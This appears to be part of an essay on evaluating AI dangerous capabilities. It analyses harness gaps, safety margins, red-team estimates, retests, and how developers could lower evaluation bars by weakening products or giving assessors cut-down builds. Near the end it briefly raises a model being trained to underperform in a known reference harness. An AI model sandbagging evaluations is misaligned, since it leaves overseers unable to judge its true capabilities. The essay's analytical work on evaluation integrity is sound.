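This objection would weaken with time if stronger models needed less help from their harnesses, but SWE-bench Verified provides only weak evidence that they do. The gap between a simple harness and the best public one was 29 points in early 2025 and about two points for Claude Opus 5.5 in Liu and Han's comparison. However, Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the tasks in every harness, which left almost no room for a gap.

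Starace expected the gap to shrink as models became stronger, and within Anthropic's range it did so only on the easier questions. These are the differences between the best and worst harness for each model, without the runs that the software fault affected:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
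| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Which company developed a model and how it was trained may therefore matter as much as how capable it is.

With computing budgets, the trend may even be the reverse. McFadyen and colleagues kept the harness fixed and compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With large budgets, the newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A token limit that was generous for last year's model could therefore hide more of the ability of this year's model.

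These results suggest that the gap closes on tasks that have become easy but remains on tasks that are still hard. Claims that a model cannot do something depend on tasks it mostly fails, so an assessor should give little weight to a small gap on a benchmark where the model scores near the maximum.

### Working out the margin

Let S be the model's measured score, g the number of points an attacker might add and T the capability threshold. The claim survives only if:

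S + g < T

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 35% in an evaluation harness that meets the product standard. The claim can tolerate any gap smaller than 15 points. If an attacker could add 5 points, the model would reach 40% and the claim would stand. If an attacker could add 28, it would reach 63% and the claim would be false. The gaps measured elsewhere fall on both sides:

| Where the gap appeared | Gap | 35% plus the gap | Does the claim stand? |
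|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 on software repairs, simplest harness and Claude Code | 2 points | 37% | Yes |
| FrontierMath, 1 million and 10 million tokens, average of six models | 12 points | 47% | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 on GAIA, faulty runs counted as failures | 14 points | 49% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 on software repairs, tight context window | 17 points | 52% | No |
| Opus 4.7 on GAIA, faulty runs left out | 28 points | 63% | No |
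| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repairs, simple harness and best public one | 29 points | 64% | No |

For Opus 4.7, changing how faulty runs are treated is enough to reverse the answer. None of these gaps comes from attackers working on dangerous tasks, so a developer can't simply use the gap in one row as its margin.

It is also unclear how to apply a gap measured on one test to another. Opus 4.7's rise from 56% to 84% was a gain of 28 points, but it also meant solving 64% of the tasks it had failed. For a model that scores 10%, adding 28 points gives 38%, which is below the threshold, while solving 64% of its failures gives 67%, which is well above it. The second figure is probably too high, because many of the tasks are likely to be far beyond a model that fails nine in ten. Even so, a low score is not enough to rule out the model crossing the threshold without some evidence about the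 tasks it failed.

For computing alone, the developer can estimate the gap from its own test. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the token limit:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose the model scores 33.5% with 25 million tokens and 35% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens (1.5 / log₁₀ 2). If the trend continued, an attacker would reach 40% with 500 million tokens and 50% with about 50 billion. This estimate of the effect of extra tokens is based on measured scores rather than a guess, but trends like this can flatten or steepen, and the calculation leaves out better harnesses, expert help and further training.

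### When the minimum becomes the target

Supporters of the standard can reply that they never offered it as an upper limit. It is meant to catch weak evaluations like the one on CORE-Bench, and it can be useful for that even if it leaves open the hardest question, which is how far a determined attacker could exceed it.

That defence of the rule is fair, but it doesn't settle how developers will use it. Once a team has matched the best product's score, its managers may see no reason to pay for another month of work. The developer then puts the team's score next to the capability threshold in its safety report, as if it were the most anyone could achieve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, as de Moor and Ziegler quote it, warned that its cyber results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" and also concluded that the models did not meet the threshold for high cyber risk. Both statements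 can be true, but a reader needs to know how much margin the developer left between the measured results and the threshold.

Developers could report both the score from elicitation that meets the product standard and an estimate, with reasons, of the highest score a relevant attacker could reach. Only the estimate should be compared with the threshold.

### Margins, outside teams and retests

Using a safety margin takes less work than any other way of producing that estimate, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. The margin should depend on the type of task, the attacker in question and how much effort testers have already made, even though one fixed margin for every danger would be simpler to apply. With a margin of 28 points and a threshold of 50%, no model scoring 22% or more could pass, even on tasks where an attacker could add almost nothing. A margin of 5 points would suit developers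 better but would have been too small to cover most of the gaps in the table. The developer should set the margin before seeing the score and say whether the threshold already includes an allowance for better elicitation, so that nobody counts it twice.

An independent team that tries to beat the developer's score can provide evidence of how large the margin is. The team needs a helpful-only model, the developer's best harness, a generous computing budget and people who know the dangerous subject. It should also have an incentive, such as a bonus for each additional task it gets the model to solve. Outsiders can find things a team has missed, as an outside researcher did for the CORE-Bench team.

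The team can work on a sample of the tasks. Suppose a model scores 10% on 100 tasks, and the team picks 20 of the 90 failures at random. After a month, it has found ways for the model to solve 4 of them. If the same share holds for the rest, a similar effort on all 90 would add 18 tasks and bring the score to 28%. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be as high as 44%, which would bring the score to 49%. That is just below a threshold of 50%, so the claim still holds, but the assessor should ask for a larger sample.

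A failed attempt by such a team is good evidence about attackers with similar or weaker resources, but much weaker evidence about a state intelligence service, which may have more people, more time and unpublished methods. The developer should therefore name the attackers its claim covers. Testers can support the claim that a model could not help a small criminal group do this, but probably no test could show that nobody could ever make the model do it.

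Retests can account for methods that improve after release. Anthropic tried to forecast such improvement by asking 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better harnesses and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two said the model was already good enough. Anthropic then questioned the five who had not answered "unlikely", decided that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic, and reported that none of the 16 believed it. It described no similar follow-up with the other eleven. Checking only the inconvenient answers can bias a survey, and repeating the tests after three months would have provided better evidence than the forecast.

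A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can commit to such retests, and should run them early when someone publishes a much better harness or training method for similar tasks. If the model's weights are public, the developer can only use a retest to warn people that the danger has grown. The margin at release therefore has to cover years of future improvement, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

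None of these additions works if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed every run on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, so that range cannot establish an upper limit for the model either.

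METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's errors of judgement, the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. This may well have been right, but it concerned the model as a whole, and no harness comparison could have confirmed it. METR said a limit based on testing alone would require more hard tasks, and a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

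## Whether the standard rewards weaker products

A developer that improves its coding agent also raises the standard its evaluations must meet. Suppose the agent used to solve 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and now solves 47. An evaluation harness that solves 42 met the standard before the improvement but no longer does. The developer has to improve the harness until it solves 47, which raises the measured score. If the capability threshold is 45, the developer must now delay the release or pay for stronger protections, even though the model hasn't changed. It would have avoided that choice by leaving its agent alone.

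This chain can fail at several points. An improvement that customers like may not make the model better at hacking or biology, and even on software tasks METR found no significant gain from using Codex or Claude Code. If the evaluation harness is already well ahead of every product, a better product doesn't require the developer to strengthen the harness. And a test score doesn't always decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, which METR said included internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research inside the company. When a decision depends on such evidence, a developer gains less from a low harness score.

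### Ways to lower the bar

A developer that wanted an easier test could ship a weaker agent. It might drop a tool, lower the default reasoning effort or leave a known fault unfixed, and every customer would get a worse product.

A developer could also reserve its best agent for its own staff. The product standard counts internal agents, so this helps the developer only if the assessor never learns of the agent or has agreed to look only at shipped products. Developers do keep strong systems to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 is a separate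 model, so the product standard would not require anyone to compare it with Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2 and included it in the risk assessment. But the case shows how much an assessor could miss by looking only at shipped products.

A developer would lose less business by leaving features out of only the version that the assessor compares than by weakening the product for every customer. One product can exist in several builds. In spring 2026, for example, some Anthropic staff were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, while customers had the public one. That was not improper, but a developer with two builds could give the assessor the weaker one.

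A developer could also finish a major improvement, hold it until the test is over and release it the following week. Some products change several times a week, so this would be hard to distinguish from the normal release schedule. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, so the best harness for a new model may be unfinished at the time of the test even if the developer is not holding anything back.

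Finally, a developer could sell access to its model and leave other companies to build strong harnesses for it. The product standard would not cover XBOW's hacking harness for GPT-5, for example, because OpenAI neither shipped nor used it. A developer with no agent of its own would have no harness to match.

### When weakening a product would pay

Let Δ be the amount by which the better product raises the chance of crossing the threshold, C the cost of crossing it and L the profit the developer would lose by weakening the product. Weakening pays if:

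Δ × C > L

Suppose weakening the product would lose the developer $200 million in profit, and crossing the threshold would cost it $2 billion. If the better product raises the chance of crossing by 5 percentage points, it adds an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer keeps the better product. If it raises the chance by 20 points, the added expected cost is $400 million, and weakening the product saves the developer a net $200 million. At 10 points, the two choices cost the same.

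The size of Δ depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the better product adds 5 points to the measured score, and chance variation in the test follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Expected score with the weaker product | Chance of crossing, weaker product | Chance of crossing, better product | Expected cost of the better product |
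|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | $3 million |
| 35% | 0.1% | 2.3% | $43 million |
| 40% | 2.3% | 15.9% | $272 million |
| 45% | 15.9% | 50.0% | $683 million |
| 50% | 50.0% | 84.1% | $683 million |
| 55% | 84.1% | 97.7% | $272 million |
| 60% | 97.7% | 99.9% | $43 million |

The developer benefits from weakening its product only in the four rows from 40% to 55%. Far below the threshold, the better product is very unlikely to push the score over it. Far above the threshold, the developer will almost certainly bear the cost whichever product it ships. The incentive also disappears if the developer has already installed the stronger protections, because C is then close to zero.

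An estimated loss of $200 million is probably too low for a large developer. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Losing 5% of that for a year would mean $1.5 billion in lost sales. If all of it were profit, weakening the product would pay only if the better version raised the chance of crossing the threshold by more than 75 percentage points.

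The less visible methods are a bigger worry because they don't reduce sales. If preparing a cut-down build for the assessor costs $5 million, the break-even point falls to a quarter of a percentage point, and cheating is profitable in every row of the table except the first. An assessor can raise the expected cost of cheating with audits. A 20% chance of discovery and a $1 billion penalty would add $200 million and move the break-even point back to just over 10 points.

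Developers can also reduce the burden of crossing a threshold by changing the threshold. thezvi expects a leading developer to modify its threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses in a way that seems harmless. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for AI research, describing the revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. A developer that can redefine a threshold has less reason to weaken its products, though this is a poor reason to let it redefine one.

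Abolishing the product standard wouldn't remove the motive for a low score. Without the rule, a developer near a threshold can run its tests in a poor harness and keep selling an excellent agent, without losing sales. With the rule, it can get the same low score only by giving up sales or deceiving the assessor. The objection is therefore a good reason to replace the rule with a better one, if one exists, but not to abolish it outright.

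### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a similar incentive since the days of Soviet planning. In the classic case, which Bhaskar describes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a factory that met its target received a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to work hard. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treated the enterprise as weighing the reward for doing well now against higher targets in later periods.

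Suppose a factory earns $1 for each unit above its target, and the planner raises the next year's target by half of any excess. Producing ten extra units earns $10 this year but raises the target by 5 units, which costs the factory $5 in each year the higher target stays in place. Two years at that target cancel the $10 gain, and after that the manager would have done better to hold back.

A later model is closer to an AI developer's position because it concerns hidden ability. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) considered a firm that knows its own productivity and a planner who doesn't know it. The planner sets a payment scheme, sees how much the firm produces, and sets a new scheme. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less in the first period to maintain that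 belief. An AI developer near a threshold would similarly benefit if the assessor underestimated its model.

In that model the planner cannot commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme, and Freixas and colleagues thought this was crucial to the ratchet effects seen in practice. If the planner could credibly promise not to change the target, factories would have much less reason to hold back. An assessor could not responsibly make a similar promise, because a higher score on dangerous tasks is evidence of what the model can do, whereas a factory's target is only a number that the planner chose.

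The analogy fails in other ways too. The factory struggles to reach its new target, but a developer can always meet the product standard by running the tests in its own best agent. It just dislikes the resulting score. The factory's reward also comes from the planner who sets its target, while the developer's comes from customers, who want a better product and don't care what the assessor thinks of it.

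Competition among buyers also matters in the ratchet research. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which workers could restrict their output to avoid tougher terms later. Workers held back substantially when the labour market had no competition but hardly at all when it did, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

Real managers may not hold back much. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good performance. Managers who had done well still saw their next targets as easier, so the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. The result was clearer where managers had more private information and where long-term commitments were more credible. AI developers have plenty of private information, but the assessor cannot credibly make long-term commitments, so the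 study is weaker evidence that developers would not hold back.

### What happened when Claude Code got worse

A short search found no case of a developer weakening a product, or hiding a strong harness, to stay below a capability threshold. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because developers have had no reason to game a rule that nobody appears to have adopted.

The closest case is an accidental one. Between March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse while the models themselves stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, they were:

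- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, began clearing it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

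Customers reacted quickly. Nolan reports cancelled subscriptions and a complaint from a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD that the tool was unusable for complex engineering. Unhappy customers had an obvious alternative in OpenAI's Codex, which by then had 4 million active users. Anthropic apologised and reset every subscriber's usage limits. A developer considering weakening its main coding product to get an easier safety test would have to expect a similar reaction, and in most circumstances the potential losses would outweigh the benefit.

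The same episode shows the limits of relying on customers. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The reasoning fault had passed human and automated code reviews, and finding its cause took more than a week. Outsiders could tell that something was wrong but could not measure it reliably. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had found a 47% fall in code quality, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% drop, although the 3% figure covers only the last of the three changes.

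Those were faults in ordinary coding, which thousands of people do all day. Few customers would notice that an agent had become worse at finding its way through a company's network or had lost a tool useful mainly in biology, and rivals have little reason to check for such changes. Competition therefore protects the parts of a product that customers pay for, and a developer trying to lower its score on dangerous tasks would weaken other parts.

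### Whether a weaker product is safer

Supporters of the standard can reply that if it did push developers towards weaker agents, people who misuse AI would have weaker agents too. This reply has some merit, because someone with little technical skill who depends on the product as sold would get less help. The developer might reasonably cite this when arguing that its deployment is safe.

A weaker product would not change the model's underlying ability, however. During the Claude Code faults, the API, which lets outside programs send requests directly to the model, worked normally, so anyone who had built a harness on it could still use the model at full strength. A group like the attackers who built their own framework around Claude Code could also replace missing features. A weaker product therefore mainly holds back the least capable misusers, but its lower score may lead the developer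 to drop protections against all misusers.

### Counting internal agents and older versions

The standard already covers internal agents, but an assessor needs a way to find them. The developer could give the assessor a signed list of every harness its staff have used with the model, along with usage records from its servers. This kind of inspection appears feasible, since METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

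Advertised scores provide a simple check for missing features. If a developer advertises that its agent solves 80% of a public coding benchmark, but the build supplied to the assessor solves 65% with the same model and budget, the developer should explain the difference. The check won't catch the removal of a feature that matters only on dangerous tasks, so the assessor should also compare the supplied build's tools and settings with those of the advertised one.

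Another amendment would stop the bar from falling when a product gets worse. This should be uncontroversial when the model stays the same, because a score it has reached is still evidence of what the model can do after the developer withdraws the agent that produced the score. An assessor who tested Claude Code at its default setting in late March would probably have set a lower bar than one who tested it in February. Keeping the February version in the comparison, or selecting high effort, would have avoided that.

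If the standard can never fall, releasing a stronger product can affect the test of every later model. The assessor would have to run each new model in the strongest old harness, even if the developer had stopped supporting it. Suppose a new feature earns $200 million in its first year and raises the chance of crossing the threshold by 5 percentage points for that year's model and each of the next three. If each crossing costs the developer $2 billion, the feature's expected cost is $400 million, and withdrawing it later would not reduce that. The developer might then never release it. Letting old harnesses drop out after a year would limit this effect while still preventing a developer from lowering the standard by withdrawing an agent just before a test.

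Improvements released after the test need a different remedy. METR (2024) suggested that evaluators measure an agent's performance later and compare it with their projections. The developer could agree to repeat a sample of the tasks 60 days after release, using whatever agents it has by then. Holding back an improvement would then gain the developer only two months, and its customers would go without the improvement during that time.

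### Including other companies' harnesses

If the bar also includes the best harness from anyone else, a developer has much less control over it. Suppose its product solves 48% of the tasks and would solve 40% after the developer weakened it:

| Best outside harness | Bar before weakening | Bar after weakening | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| 35% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
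| 45% | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

Under this amendment, the developer can lower the standard only by the amount of its lead over everyone else, which is often small on coding tasks. The amendment also covers companies that ship no agent of their own, and it includes harnesses like XBOW's.

Rivals' products can often run a developer's model. For instance, Liu and Han ran DeepSeek and Qwen models in Claude Code. But a rival may have tuned its harness to its own models and may refuse to let a competitor use it, and its internal agents would be unavailable. An assessor could reasonably require tests in two or three strong harnesses that are on sale or free to download, including one built for the dangerous subject if any exists. One company could then raise the standard a rival must meet by building an excellent harness, but the assessor should want to know if the rival's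 model is dangerous in that harness.

### A fixed outside minimum

A testing organisation or regulator could instead choose one reference harness, with fixed tools and a fixed budget, and require every evaluation harness to elicit at least as much capability from the same model. The developer's products would then not affect the standard, so weakening them would not lower it.

METR's 2024 guidelines partly set such a minimum by listing what every agent must be able to do. In the same guidelines, METR tells evaluators to try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is about what they expect. This check would expose a broken harness, but it could easily miss an outdated one like the CORE-Bench team's, which still worked well with older models.

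The organisation would therefore have to update the reference harness for each new generation of models, and somebody independent of the developers would have to pay for that work. The organisation should also keep some tasks and tools private, or a developer could train its model to do badly in the one harness it knows the assessor will use.

Replacing the product standard entirely with an outside minimum would create a worse problem, because a developer whose model scored 46% in the reference harness and 58% in the developer's own agent could report only the 46%. The assessor therefore has to count the 58%, but doing so brings back some of the incentive to avoid building or testing such an agent. An outside minimum can limit how much a developer gains by weakening its products, but only a rule that ignored the developer's own evidence could eliminate that gain.
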